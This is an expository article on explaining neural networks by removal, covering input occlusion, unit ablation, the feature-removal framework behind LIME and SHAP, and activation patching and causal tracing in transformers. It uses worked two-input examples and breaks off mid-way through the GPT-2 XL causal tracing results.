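# Explaining neural networks by removal: occlusion of inputs and ablation of internal parts

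## What does it mean to remove part of an input or part of a network?

Explanation by removal is a family of techniques for finding out what a neural network's output depends on. A researcher runs the network on an input, removes part of the input or part of the network, runs the network again and compares the two outputs. A large change suggests that the removed part mattered. Researchers in explainable AI mostly remove parts of the input, for instance by covering a patch of a photograph. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network, remove or overwrite internal parts. The two groups run similar experiments but have worked largely separately and use different vocabularies.

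Removal experiments are worth running because nobody writes a network's rules by hand. Training adjusts millions of numbers until the outputs are mostly right, and a person who reads those numbers afterwards learns very little about why the network gave one answer rather than another.

### A trained network and its parts

A trained neural network is a mathematical function. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies a typical one, an image classifier that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs 1,000 probabilities, one for each category. The network has eight layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and adds constants called biases. Most layers then replace every negative result with zero, an operation written max(0, x). The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Zeiler and Fergus set them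 by training on 1.3 million labelled photographs. They made 70 passes through the photographs, repeatedly comparing the network's output with the true labels and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

A feature is one part of an input, such as a pixel, an image patch, a word token or a column in a table. A component is one internal part of the network, from a single neuron to a whole layer. In language models, it is often an attention head, a block that moves information from one word position to another. A component's activation is the value it takes on a given input. In image networks, a component can also be a channel, which is the grid of activations a layer produces by sliding one small filter over the whole picture. Zeiler and Fergus call a channel a "feature map", and other authors call it a "unit".

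The data distribution is the range of inputs from which the training examples came, along with how often each kind occurs. For this classifier, those inputs are photographs. The function will also return 1,000 probabilities for a grid of random colours, but training did not directly constrain what those probabilities should be. Similarly, ordinary photographs produce only some of the arithmetically possible combinations of activations inside the network. An input outside the data distribution, or an internal state that no input from the distribution produces, is called off-distribution.

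### A grey square and a silenced unit

Zeiler and Fergus used a method called occlusion to test whether their classifier located the object in a picture or only used its surroundings. They covered part of the picture with a grey square and ran the network, then repeated this with the square in new positions until they had covered every part of the picture. At each position they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the total activation of one channel in the fifth layer. They chose the channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered picture.

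One of their three displayed examples is a Pomeranian with a ball. When the grey square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball". The new label is stronger evidence than the drop alone that the network relied on the face, because the ball was still visible. If the square had merely disrupted the network, there would be no particular reason to expect that label. In the second example, a picture of a car, the strongest fifth-layer channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the output depended most on the wheel. In the third, a picture with several objects, the strongest channel responded to human faces, but the output depended on the dog. So the strongest channel may respond to a different part of the picture from the one that most affects the output, and a researcher who looked only at activations would have misjudged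 both cases.

The survey *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) writes the occlusion score of patch i as

R_i = f(x) − f(x ⊙ (1 − m_i)),

where x is the input, f(x) is the output of interest, m_i is a mask equal to one on the patch and zero elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids element by element. The formula puts zeros where the patch was. That is close to what the grey square did, since Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average value of each pixel from every image before training, so that a zero in the network's input stands for an average, greyish pixel.

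A positive score means that covering the patch lowered the output, but covering a patch can also raise the output, which gives a negative score. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on a different way of making heatmaps, reports negative regions in its occlusion maps for the class "tiger cat" and suggests that they may contain other, confusing classes. The researcher also has to choose the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* tested sizes from 10 to 90 pixels and chose 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps.

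The second basic experiment, called ablation, leaves the input unchanged and disables a component of the network. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet, an early image network, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. They chose a unit that responded to beds and set its weights and bias to zero, which made its activation zero on every image. On photographs held back from training, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. The result depends heavily on which output the researcher measures, because the effect of losing a bed detector almost disappears when averaged over 365 categories.

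Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did the same with groups of units in a larger network. They set the chosen units' outputs to zero and left the rest of the network unchanged, without retraining it. For the category "ski resort", the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting those four to zero reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places from 81.4% to 64.0%. Setting the top twenty to zero reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but accuracy over all the categories fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

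Zhou and colleagues tested whether zeroing any handful of units in AlexNet would do such damage. Ablating the ten most informative units for a class reduced accuracy on that class by more than 40 percentage points on average, while ablating randomly chosen units made a negligible difference. The damage therefore depends on which units are removed. It is harder to tell whether the size of the damage measures what those units normally contribute, and the comparison with random units does not settle this.

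(Machine-learning papers also use "ablation" for something else. Zeiler and Fergus, in the same paper, deleted whole layers and trained each reduced design from scratch. That compares different trained networks. The ablations of Zhou, Bau and their colleagues compare two versions of one network that differ only in the silenced units.)

### The method of difference

Both experiments rely on what the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill called the method of difference. If two cases are alike in every circumstance but one, and an effect appears in only one of them, the circumstance that differs is the cause of the effect or an indispensable part of the cause. Mill's example is a man who dies when he is shot through the heart. He was in full health a moment earlier and everything else was the same, so the wound killed him.

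Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace 26 methods of explaining models back to this reasoning. They also connect it with what psychologists call subtractive counterfactual thinking, which means imagining that an event had not happened in order to judge its influence. *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* gives the example of people who tell themselves they would have caught the train if they hadn't had that drink.

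A neural network seems an ideal subject for Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in everything but one circumstance. Mill thought that nature seldom supplies such closely matched cases but that experimenters can usually make them. We can't repeat a past event with one thing changed, but anyone with a copy of a network can rerun it as often as they like, keeping the image and parameters the same except for the part removed, and each run takes a fraction of a second.

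Removing just one part is difficult. A function of 224 × 224 pixels requires a number for every pixel, so it can't accept an image with a hole in it. Covert and colleagues note that most models need all their features to make a prediction, so withholding a feature isn't enough to remove it. The same is true inside the network, where the next layer's weighted sum requires an activation from every component that feeds it.

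Leaving the term w·h out of a sum is the same as setting h to zero, and nothing in the arithmetic marks that zero as missing rather than measured. In a table of patients, for example, a zero in the age column describes a newborn. Zero is an ordinary value for the bed unit, which outputs it whenever its weighted sum is negative. But for a component whose activation stays near 5 on every photograph, zero would be an extreme value, and the layers after it would still compute with it.

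A researcher who removes part of an input or network has to choose a value to replace it. Some use zero, some use another default such as grey, and some average the output over many values drawn from real data. In Covert and colleagues' framework, this choice is the first of three that define a method. In the terms of the speculative-thinking review, the researcher wants a subtractive counterfactual but has to settle for a substitutive one, in which something else takes the place of the missing part ("if I had studied instead of playing video games").

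Covering the dog's face with a grey square removes the face but also adds a flat region with four straight edges, and the change in output reflects both. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* mentions these visual artefacts as the reason some researchers fill the gap with generated image content instead of grey. Mill describes a similar problem with antidotes to poison in *A System Of Logic, Ratiocinative And Inductive*. He points out that two cases which differ by a single substance may still differ in many ways, because "every substance has innumerable properties", so an antidote might work through some property other than the one the chemist has in mind.

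### The two-input example

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how far a replacement value can mislead. It has two inputs and one output:

f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + 3·max(0, x1 − x2).

Suppose the data contain only two inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), each half the time. Then x1 − x2 is always zero, so the last term contributes nothing and the network computes x1 + x2 on all the data.

Now take the input (1, 1), where the output is 2, and remove each input in turn by setting it to zero.

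| Run | x1 + x2 | 3·max(0, x1 − x2) | Output | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | – |
| x2 set to zero: (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| x1 set to zero: (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 − 1 = +1 |

Removing x2 doubles the output, even though x2 adds 1 to it at (1, 1), where x1 + x2 is the only nonzero term. Setting x2 to zero takes away that 1, but it also makes the inputs unequal, so the other term rises from 0 to 3. The increase therefore comes entirely from the replacement value, and the score of −2 doesn't mean, as it would in the usual reading, that x2 had been holding the output down by 2. The *Grad-CAM* reading, which would attribute the increase to a confusing second class, doesn't apply either, because there is no such class here.

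A second network, g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2, leaves out the last term of f. The two networks give identical outputs on every input in the data, but zeroing x2 at (1, 1) gives x2 a score of +1 in g and −2 in f. The scores differ because they depend on each function's value at (1, 0), a point that never occurs in the data.

The 4 is correct because f returns 4 at (1, 0), and it is useful to anyone who expects such inputs to occur. But it doesn't explain what x2 was doing at (1, 1). Writing about laws that people extend beyond the range of their observations, Mill warns of the general hazard of a property that "lies dormant in the circumstances we are able to observe".

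The same example works inside a network. Suppose the first layer has two units that copy the inputs, h1 = x1 and h2 = x2, and the next layer computes h1 + h2 + 3·max(0, h1 − h2). At the input (1, 1), ablating h2 by setting its activation to zero gives an output of 4, and ablating h1 the same way gives 1. These outputs match the table because occluding an input in this network is equivalent to ablating the unit that copies it. Each input affects the output only through that unit, so the next layer receives the same values whether the input or the unit is set to zero.

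Real networks rarely copy their inputs so neatly, so it is unclear how much the occlusion and ablation traditions have in common beyond the arithmetic of substituting a number and subtracting two outputs. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the two traditions share a great deal. They class Zeiler and Fergus's grey square and the unit ablations of Bau and colleagues as the same technique, direct perturbation, applied to different objects. They also report the opposing view that each field has its own motives and good practices and benefits from developing separately.

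The other question is whether researchers in either tradition can trust their measurements, since a photograph with a grey square in it, or a layer with one activation forced to zero, may be to a large network what (1, 0) is to the small one.

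## How does one framework cover occlusion, LIME and SHAP?

LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used explanation methods, look quite different from occlusion, which slides a grey square over a photograph. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, divides a picture into segments and makes many copies, each with a different random combination of segments greyed out. It runs the model on every copy and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which segments are visible. A segment's score is its coefficient in that formula. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, scores each feature by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages the feature's effect over every possible set of other features.

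Like occlusion, LIME and SHAP hide features and rerun the model. Covert and colleagues, two of whom developed SHAP, build their framework on this shared step. They describe each of the 26 methods they cover by three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it records while features are missing, and how it summarises the recorded values. The choices are independent, so a researcher can combine any removal method with any behaviour and any summary.

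### What counts as removing a feature

Since a network f can't run on an incomplete input, Covert and colleagues define a second object, the subset function F(x_S), where S is the set of features that remain available and x_S is their values. F must satisfy one condition. If two inputs x and x′ agree on every feature in S, F must give the same output for both, however much they differ elsewhere:

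F(x, S) = F(x′, S) whenever x_S = x′_S.

This defines removal exactly: a feature is removed when its value can no longer affect the result. Most methods also keep F equal to f, the model under study, when S contains every feature.

Two common procedures fail the condition. Some image methods remove a region by blurring it, but the blurred region still depends on the original pixels, and large objects such as mountains remain recognizable. The default version of LIME for tables removes a category from a column by drawing a replacement from the column's other categories. If the column contains only "yes" and "no", it always replaces "yes" with "no", so the replacement still reveals the original value. Covert and colleagues count these methods among the 26 but conclude that they don't fully remove features.

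The table gives five removals that satisfy the condition. S̄ stands for the removed features, X for an input drawn at random from the data, and E for an average. The last column applies each formula to the two-input example, f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + 3·max(0, x1 − x2), when only x1 = 1 is available.

| Removal | Formula for F(x_S) | Output when only x1 = 1 is available |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | f(x_S, 0) | 4 |
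| Default values r | f(x_S, r_S̄) | 3, if the default is the mean, 0.5 |
| Marginal averaging | E[f(x_S, X_S̄)] | 3 |
| Conditional averaging | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | 2 |
| Separately trained models | f_S(x_S) | 2, if the model for x1 alone fits the same data |

Marginal averaging draws x2 from the data regardless of x1. Half the draws give (1, 0), where the output is 4, and half give (1, 1), where it is 2, so the average is 3. Conditional averaging uses only the values of x2 that occur with x1 = 1. In this data, those values are all 1, so the output is 2.

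Fixed values, marginal averaging and conditional averaging are versions of one formula, as Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) write in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. Each averages f over some distribution of replacement values, and a fixed value is a distribution with all its weight on one point. Training separate models is different, because the model f_S is trained from the start on the features in S and may share nothing with f except its training data.

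### What to record and how to summarise it

After defining F, a researcher chooses what number u(S) to record for each set S of available features. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP record the model's prediction for one input, so u(S) = F(x_S). Other methods record the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is, either for one labelled input or averaged over a dataset. They put a minus sign in front of the loss so that informative features raise u. Using the prediction can give very different results from using the loss for the same feature. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, note that a feature may have a large effect on a model's output and still contribute little to its accuracy.

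The remaining choice is how to summarize the values u(S). With d features there are 2^d possible sets S. A table with 12 columns has 4,096 sets, but a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and no computer could evaluate every set of them. Occlusion compares the full set D only with the d sets that each lack one feature, which gives feature i the score u(D) − u(D without i). Other methods consider many more sets, usually by sampling them. Some methods return a short list of important features instead of a score for each feature.

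In the shorter paper that preceded their full account, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, lay the methods out in a grid. These are some of its entries:

| Method | Removal | Recorded behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction | Remove one feature |
| RISE | Zeros | Prediction | Mean when included |
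| LIME for images | Default values | Prediction | Linear fit |
| LIME for tables | Values that depend on the original | Prediction | Linear fit |
| KernelSHAP | Marginal averaging | Prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Marginal averaging | Loss over the dataset | Remove one feature |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | Separately trained models | Loss over the dataset | Remove one feature |

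RISE repeatedly hides about half of an image at random and scores each part by the model's average output over the runs in which that part was visible. KernelSHAP is a practical implementation of SHAP. A permutation test shuffles the values in one column of a table and measures how much the model's loss rises. Leave-one-covariate-out deletes the column, trains a new model without it and compares the two models' losses.

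The grid places methods from separate literatures close together. The permutation test and leave-one-covariate-out differ only in how they remove the column, and occlusion and RISE differ only in how they summarise each feature's influence. Each empty position is a method that nobody had proposed but that Covert and colleagues consider usable.

### Shapley values on the two-input example

Shapley's problem, in 1953, was how to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players of a cooperative game. Here the players are features, and the payoff is u. The Shapley value of feature i is

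φ_i = (1/d) · Σ [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every set S that lacks i, |S| is the number of features in S, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. The formula is easier to grasp as a procedure. Start with no features, add them one at a time in a random order, and note how much u changes when i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders.

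No other scoring rule has all four of these properties. The scores add up to the difference between u with all features and u with none. Features with identical effects on every set receive equal scores. A feature that never changes u receives zero. If u is the sum of two other payoffs, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those payoffs.

For f at the input (1, 1), removal by zeros gives u the value 0 with no inputs, 4 with x1 alone, 1 with x2 alone, and 2 with both. Adding x1 first raises the output from 0 to 4, and adding x2 then lowers it to 2. Adding x2 first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding x1 then raises it to 2. The effect of x1 is therefore 4 or 1, depending on the order, with an average of 2.5. The effect of x2 is −2 or 1, with an average of −0.5.

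Conditional removal gives 1 when no inputs are kept, because the output is 0 on half the data and 2 on the other half. It gives 2 with x1 alone, x2 alone or both. Whichever input is added first raises the output by 1, and the other adds nothing, so each input scores 0.5.

The scores 2.5 and −0.5 describe the function f over a square of four points, two of which never occur in the data. They correctly reflect that x1 can greatly raise the output when x2 is 0, and that x2 suppresses this effect. The scores 0.5 and 0.5 describe what someone learns about the output from being told one of the inputs. Learning either input raises the expected output from 1 to 2, and because both inputs carry the same information, they share this increase equally. Marginal averaging, which KernelSHAP uses, gives scores between these, 1.25 and −0.25.

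Changing the summary while keeping the removal fixed also changes the scores, as the table shows. Each cell gives the score of x1, then the score of x2.

| Summary | Removal by zeros | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Mean when included | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Shapley value | 2.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The scores in the top right cell are zero because the two inputs are duplicates, so when either is removed, the other still determines the output. Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to a group of correlated features that matter a great deal together.

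LIME's linear fit looks like a different kind of summary, but Covert and colleagues show that it contains several of the others. LIME looks for coefficients b0, b1, …, bd such that b0 plus the coefficients of the available features comes close to u(S) for every S. The user decides how heavily to weight the error on each set, and may add a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. Without the penalty, the choice of weights settles which scores come out. Weighting only the full set and the sets that lack one feature gives the occlusion scores. Weighting all sets equally gives the Banzhaf value, another quantity from game theory, which averages a feature's effect equally over all sets of the others. The Shapley value results from the weights

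(d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)].

In the two-input example, the formula divides by zero for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must match both exactly. When removed inputs are set to zero, this requires b0 = 0 and b1 + b2 = 2. The two remaining targets, 4 for x1 alone and 1 for x2 alone, have equal weight. The best fit misses each by 1.5, which gives b1 = 2.5 and b2 = −0.5, the Shapley values again. So LIME for images and SHAP differ only in their replacement values, their weights and whether they include a penalty.

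### The argument for conditional averaging

Covert and colleagues consider some ways of removing features better than others. A classifier's output f(x) estimates the probability of a label given the whole input. They propose interpreting F(x_S) as an estimate of that probability given only the features in S, and the laws of probability then constrain F. Suppose a doctor knows the chance of an illness at every age for patients who are otherwise like this one, but doesn't know this patient's age. The only coherent estimate is the average of those chances, weighted by how common each age is among such patients.

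Covert and colleagues prove more generally that, for any given distribution of inputs, exactly one subset function agrees with f on complete inputs and obeys the laws of probability. That function averages f over the conditional distribution of the removed features. A similar proof covers models that predict a number. In the two-input example, a forecaster who trusts f and learns only that x1 = 1 should predict 2, because x2 is then certain to be 1. Setting x2 to zero instead gives 4, which is higher than any output of f on the data.

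The proof allows other removals to obey the laws of probability under some distributions. Fixed default values obey them for an imaginary population in which features always take those values. Marginal averaging obeys them for the real population if its features are independent of one another. Only conditional averaging obeys them for the real population however its features are correlated. Nobody knows the conditional distribution of a real dataset exactly, so researchers have to approximate it.

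Conditional averaging also lets us interpret u(S) in terms of information. Suppose the model is optimal, meaning it outputs the true probability of each label. Then F(x_S) is the true probability given the features in S. If the recorded behaviour is the standard classification loss over a dataset, u(S) equals, up to a constant, the mutual information between those features and the label, which is how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the label. In the two-input example, let the label be whether the output is 0 or 2. Either input alone provides one bit of information about the label, and both together still provide only one bit, so the Shapley value gives each input half a bit.

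This interpretation holds only approximately for real models, because they are not optimal. It is better justified for methods that compare F(x_S) with the model's own full output instead of the true label. Those methods measure how much the available features reveal about what the model will output, which doesn't require the model to be right.

The argument depends on treating F(x_S) as a forecast. A researcher who wants to know how f computes its output isn't forecasting a label and has no obvious reason to accept that premise. Covert and colleagues concede that, in practice, conditional averaging can give credit to a feature the model does not use. For example, a third network, h(x1, x2) = 2·x1, ignores x2. It agrees with f on all the data, and conditional removal again gives x1 and x2 scores of 0.5 each.

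More generally, Lin and colleagues prove that conditional removal gives equal scores to any two models that agree on the data distribution, even if they differ elsewhere. With fixed values or marginal averaging, equal scores are guaranteed only if the models agree on every possible input. When removed inputs are set to zero, for example, the networks get different Shapley values: 2.5 and −0.5 for f, 1 and 1 for the plain sum g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2, and 2 and 0 for h.

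Whether crediting an unused feature is a fault depends on the explanation's purpose. A lender's model might ignore an applicant's sex but rely on other columns that reveal it. Conditional averaging would then give sex a nonzero score, which is useful to someone looking for bias. Covert and colleagues say that other ways of removing features may be preferable for users who care about how a model calculates its predictions. Researchers still disagree about which to choose.

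### Thirty methods on census data

To test how much these choices matter on real data, Covert and colleagues trained a model that used 12 facts about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The model was a set of decision trees built with LightGBM, not a neural network, but the removal methods work on any function that can be run.

The researchers combined six ways of removing features with five ways of summarizing the effects, making 30 methods, most of them new. The removals were default values, three kinds of averaging that ignore the values of the features kept, separately trained models, and a surrogate, which is one additional model trained to reproduce the original model's outputs when random sets of features are missing. The surrogate approximates conditional averaging. The summaries were the effect of removing one feature, the effect of adding one feature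 when all others are missing, the mean when a feature is included, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value. They then explained the predictions for 256 people with every method and measured how much the explanations differed.

Among the summaries, the mean when included was very different from the rest. It averages only the runs that include a feature, so its scores are average outputs rather than changes in output. Shapley and Banzhaf values were close to each other. Among the removal methods, using default values and averaging over a uniform range of values produced explanations unlike all the others. Drawing each missing feature separately from the data gave almost the same explanations as drawing all the missing features together from one person's record.

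Covert and colleagues also compared how closely each removal method approximates true conditional averaging. They couldn't compute the true version, so they used the separately trained models, one for each subset of the 12 features, as the reference. The surrogate came closest on average, though it occasionally made large errors. The two methods that average over values from the data were sometimes about as close, but usually less so. Default values and uniform averaging tended to be far off.

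This ranking measures closeness to conditional averaging, and so it can't show that conditional averaging is the right goal. A researcher who wanted to know how the original model calculates its output would not choose separately trained models as the reference, since they are different models. The census data may also understate the differences between removals. The close agreement between drawing missing features separately and drawing them together suggests, as the authors note, that dependencies among the features were weak or that the model had not captured them. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend on one another far more strongly. (A separate experiment in the same paper, on handwritten digits, found that scores for grading explanations favour methods that remove features in the same way as the score does.)

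### Breaking the function into parts

Gevaert and Saeys later gave a stricter account of the part of the framework that produces numerical scores. In their definition, a score must be a weighted sum of the recorded values of u, with weights that the method fixes in advance. Their main tool is a way of splitting f into a constant, a part for each feature alone, a part for each pair, and so on up to a part for all the features together. To find the part g_S that belongs to a set S, they remove every feature outside S and subtract all the parts that belong to smaller sets within S:

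g_S = F(x_S) − (the sum of g_T over all sets T strictly inside S).

The parts always add up to f. Gevaert and Saeys prove that every way of splitting a function into such a sum comes from some choice of how to remove features, so choosing a removal method is the same as choosing how to divide a function into main effects and interactions. The table shows the parts at (1, 1) for f and for the plain sum g.

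| Part | f, zeros | g, zeros | f or g, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 alone | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 together | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The Shapley value divides each part equally among the features it involves. When zeros replace the removed features of f, x1 receives 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 and x2 receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. With conditional removal, each receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

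The parts contain information that is lost in the Shapley values. The −3 is a real interaction in f, because x1 no longer has its large effect when x2 is present. The −1 under conditional removal appears even for g, which adds its inputs and has no interaction. It corrects for counting the same rise in the expected output twice, once for x1 and once for x2, so it is not evidence that x1 and x2 interact in the network.

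Gevaert and Saeys call a decomposition minimal if it never introduces an interaction that the function could do without. They show that fixed values and marginal averaging give minimal decompositions and that conditional averaging does not. The Shapley value is guaranteed to be zero for a feature that never changes u, but under conditional removal a feature can change u without entering f. Their example is the function f(x1, x2) = x1, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is σ. At the point (0, 1), conditional removal gives the unused x2 a Shapley value of −σ/2, which is −0.4 when the correlation is 0.8. With a minimal decomposition, the Shapley value of an unused feature is always zero.

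The paper also includes a representation theorem showing that every method that fits the definition is a weighted sum over a cooperative game, possibly after adding a constant. This includes occlusion and leave-one-covariate-out, whose inventors did not have game theory in mind. The theorem follows almost at once from the definition, which already requires weighted sums, though the authors call the result surprising. The decomposition is more useful because it lets us predict how a method will treat unused features and features that don't interact.

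The two accounts disagree about LIME. Covert and colleagues find that the image version removes features properly and the table version doesn't. Gevaert and Saeys accept the table version under certain conditions, but say the image version isn't guaranteed to fit. They disagree partly because they describe different procedures. Gevaert and Saeys assume that LIME for tables inserts a fixed value, whereas Covert and colleagues describe the software's default, which uses the original value to choose the replacement. That default would fail the stricter definition too. Gevaert and Saeys object to the image version for a separate reason, which is that LIME divides every picture into its own segments, leaving no fixed list of features for a single set of weights to apply to.

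### Methods outside the framework

Several families of explanation don't remove anything. Gradient methods calculate how the output responds to an infinitesimal change in each feature. One of them, integrated gradients, adds up these responses along a path of inputs. Propagation methods start from the output and pass credit backwards through the layers. Some researchers instead build models simple enough to read directly. Counterfactual explanations look for a small change to the input that would alter the decision, such as a higher income that would get a loan approved. They give features new values but don't try to represent their absence. Covert and colleagues' framework includes methods that return a list of important features, but Gevaert and Saeys's excludes them because they don't produce scores.

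Researchers have more freedom in choosing what to record. Covert and colleagues say that u(S) can be the value of a hidden layer or of any other step in a model's computation. For example, Zeiler and Fergus tracked a fifth-layer channel while moving their grey square, though they only observed the channel and still covered pixels. All 26 methods remove features of the input rather than components of the network.

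## How is information removed from inside a network?

To remove a component's information, researchers run the network normally up to that component, then replace its activation with another value. The later layers run on the new value, and the researchers compare the final output with that of an unmodified run.

Most recent work of this kind studies transformers, the design behind today's language models.

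### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, and every layer adds something to that vector. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the vector at position i after layer l as

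h_i^(l) = h_i^(l−1) + a_i^(l) + m_i^(l).

The term a is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions. The term m is the output of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one position at a time. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. It then converts the logits into probabilities.

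An attention head computes a vector called a query at the current position and compares it with vectors called keys, one at that position and one at each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head copies from the key's position. Researchers say the head "attends" to the positions it copies from most.

Each component's output is a separate term in a sum, so a program can overwrite one term without overwriting the others. But every later component takes the sum as input, so changing one head in layer 2 can affect the output either directly or by altering what any of the later heads and MLPs compute.

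### What to write in the component's place

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses a notation that covers the common choices. A(x) is the activation of component A on input x, and M_A(x, a) is the model's output on x with that activation set to a. The last column of the table applies each choice to h2 in the two-input example at (1, 1), where the second layer computes h1 + h2 + 3·max(0, h1 − h2) and the output before any removal is 2.

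| Replacement | Formula | Output when h2 is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | M_A(x, 0) | 4 |
| Mean ablation | M_A(x, E[A(X′)]) | 3 |
| Resample ablation | M_A(x, A(X′)) | 4 or 2, with equal chance |
| Counterfactual ablation | M_A(x, A(π(x))) | 4 |
| Counterfactual mean ablation | M_A(x, E[A(π(X′))]) | 3 |
| Gaussian noising | M_A(x, A(x) + ε) | 2.5 if ε = 0.5; 3 if ε = −0.5 |

X′ is another input drawn at random from the data, and ε is noise drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The function π turns an input into a counterfactual version that keeps most of the original but changes the detail under study. In the table, π swaps (1, 1) and (0, 0).

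Li and Janson call a method total ablation if the replacement value is statistically independent of the current input. Zero, mean and resample ablation meet this condition. Gaussian noising doesn't, because it only adds noise to the original activation. Counterfactual ablation doesn't either. If the counterfactual input changes one name in a sentence, for example, the replacement activation still reflects the rest of the sentence.

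Resample and counterfactual ablation replace an activation with one from a run on a different input, a procedure called activation patching. Unlike setting the activation to zero, this can change one fact and keep others. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". An activation in the middle of the network may carry several facts at once, such as that the text is English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Setting the activation to zero removes all of them. Replacing it with the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and grammar, while using an Italian version of the original prompt changes the language but keeps the landmark.

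This precision limits what patching can find. For example, two prompts might ask which country a person leads, one naming Angela Merkel and the other Joe Biden. Patching between them can reveal components that depend on which leader is named, but not a component that represents only that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing on both prompts.

### Breaking a clean run or repairing a corrupted one

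Patching needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. A researcher can copy activations from the run on either prompt into the run on the other.

Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the original activation was necessary for it. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and if the behaviour returns, the clean activation was sufficient to restore it. Ablation with zeros or means resembles noising, since it also replaces an activation in a clean run to test whether the behaviour breaks.

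Heimersheim and Nanda warn that these experiments aren't mirror images, and they show why with a component C that depends on two others, A and B:

| How C works | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Breaks the behaviour | Changes nothing, because B is still corrupted |
| C needs either A or B | Changes nothing, because B is still clean | Restores the behaviour |

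Noising alone will miss A and B when either one is enough for C, and denoising alone will miss them when C needs both. The two methods also give different numbers in the two-input example. With (1, 1) as the clean input and (0, 0) as the corrupted one, noising h2 raises the output from 2 to 4, while denoising h2 raises it from 0 to 1.

"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here, because a late activation already reflects the computation of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, although the neuron could not have produced its clean activation without the head. In the extreme case, restoring the last layer's vector at the final position restores the whole answer for any task.

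### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues used denoising to study where a language model recalls facts. They studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and a program saves the vector at every position and layer.
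2. In the corrupted run, the program adds Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, which is enough to hide most of the subject's identity.
3. In the restored run, the program adds the noise again but, at one position and one layer, writes back the vector from the clean run. Everything after that point is recomputed.

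The total effect of the corruption is P_clean(o) − P_corrupted(o), where P(o) is the probability of the correct answer o. The indirect effect of one vector is P_restored(o) − P_corrupted(o). Meng and colleagues averaged both effects over 1,000 facts that the model knew. The noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points.

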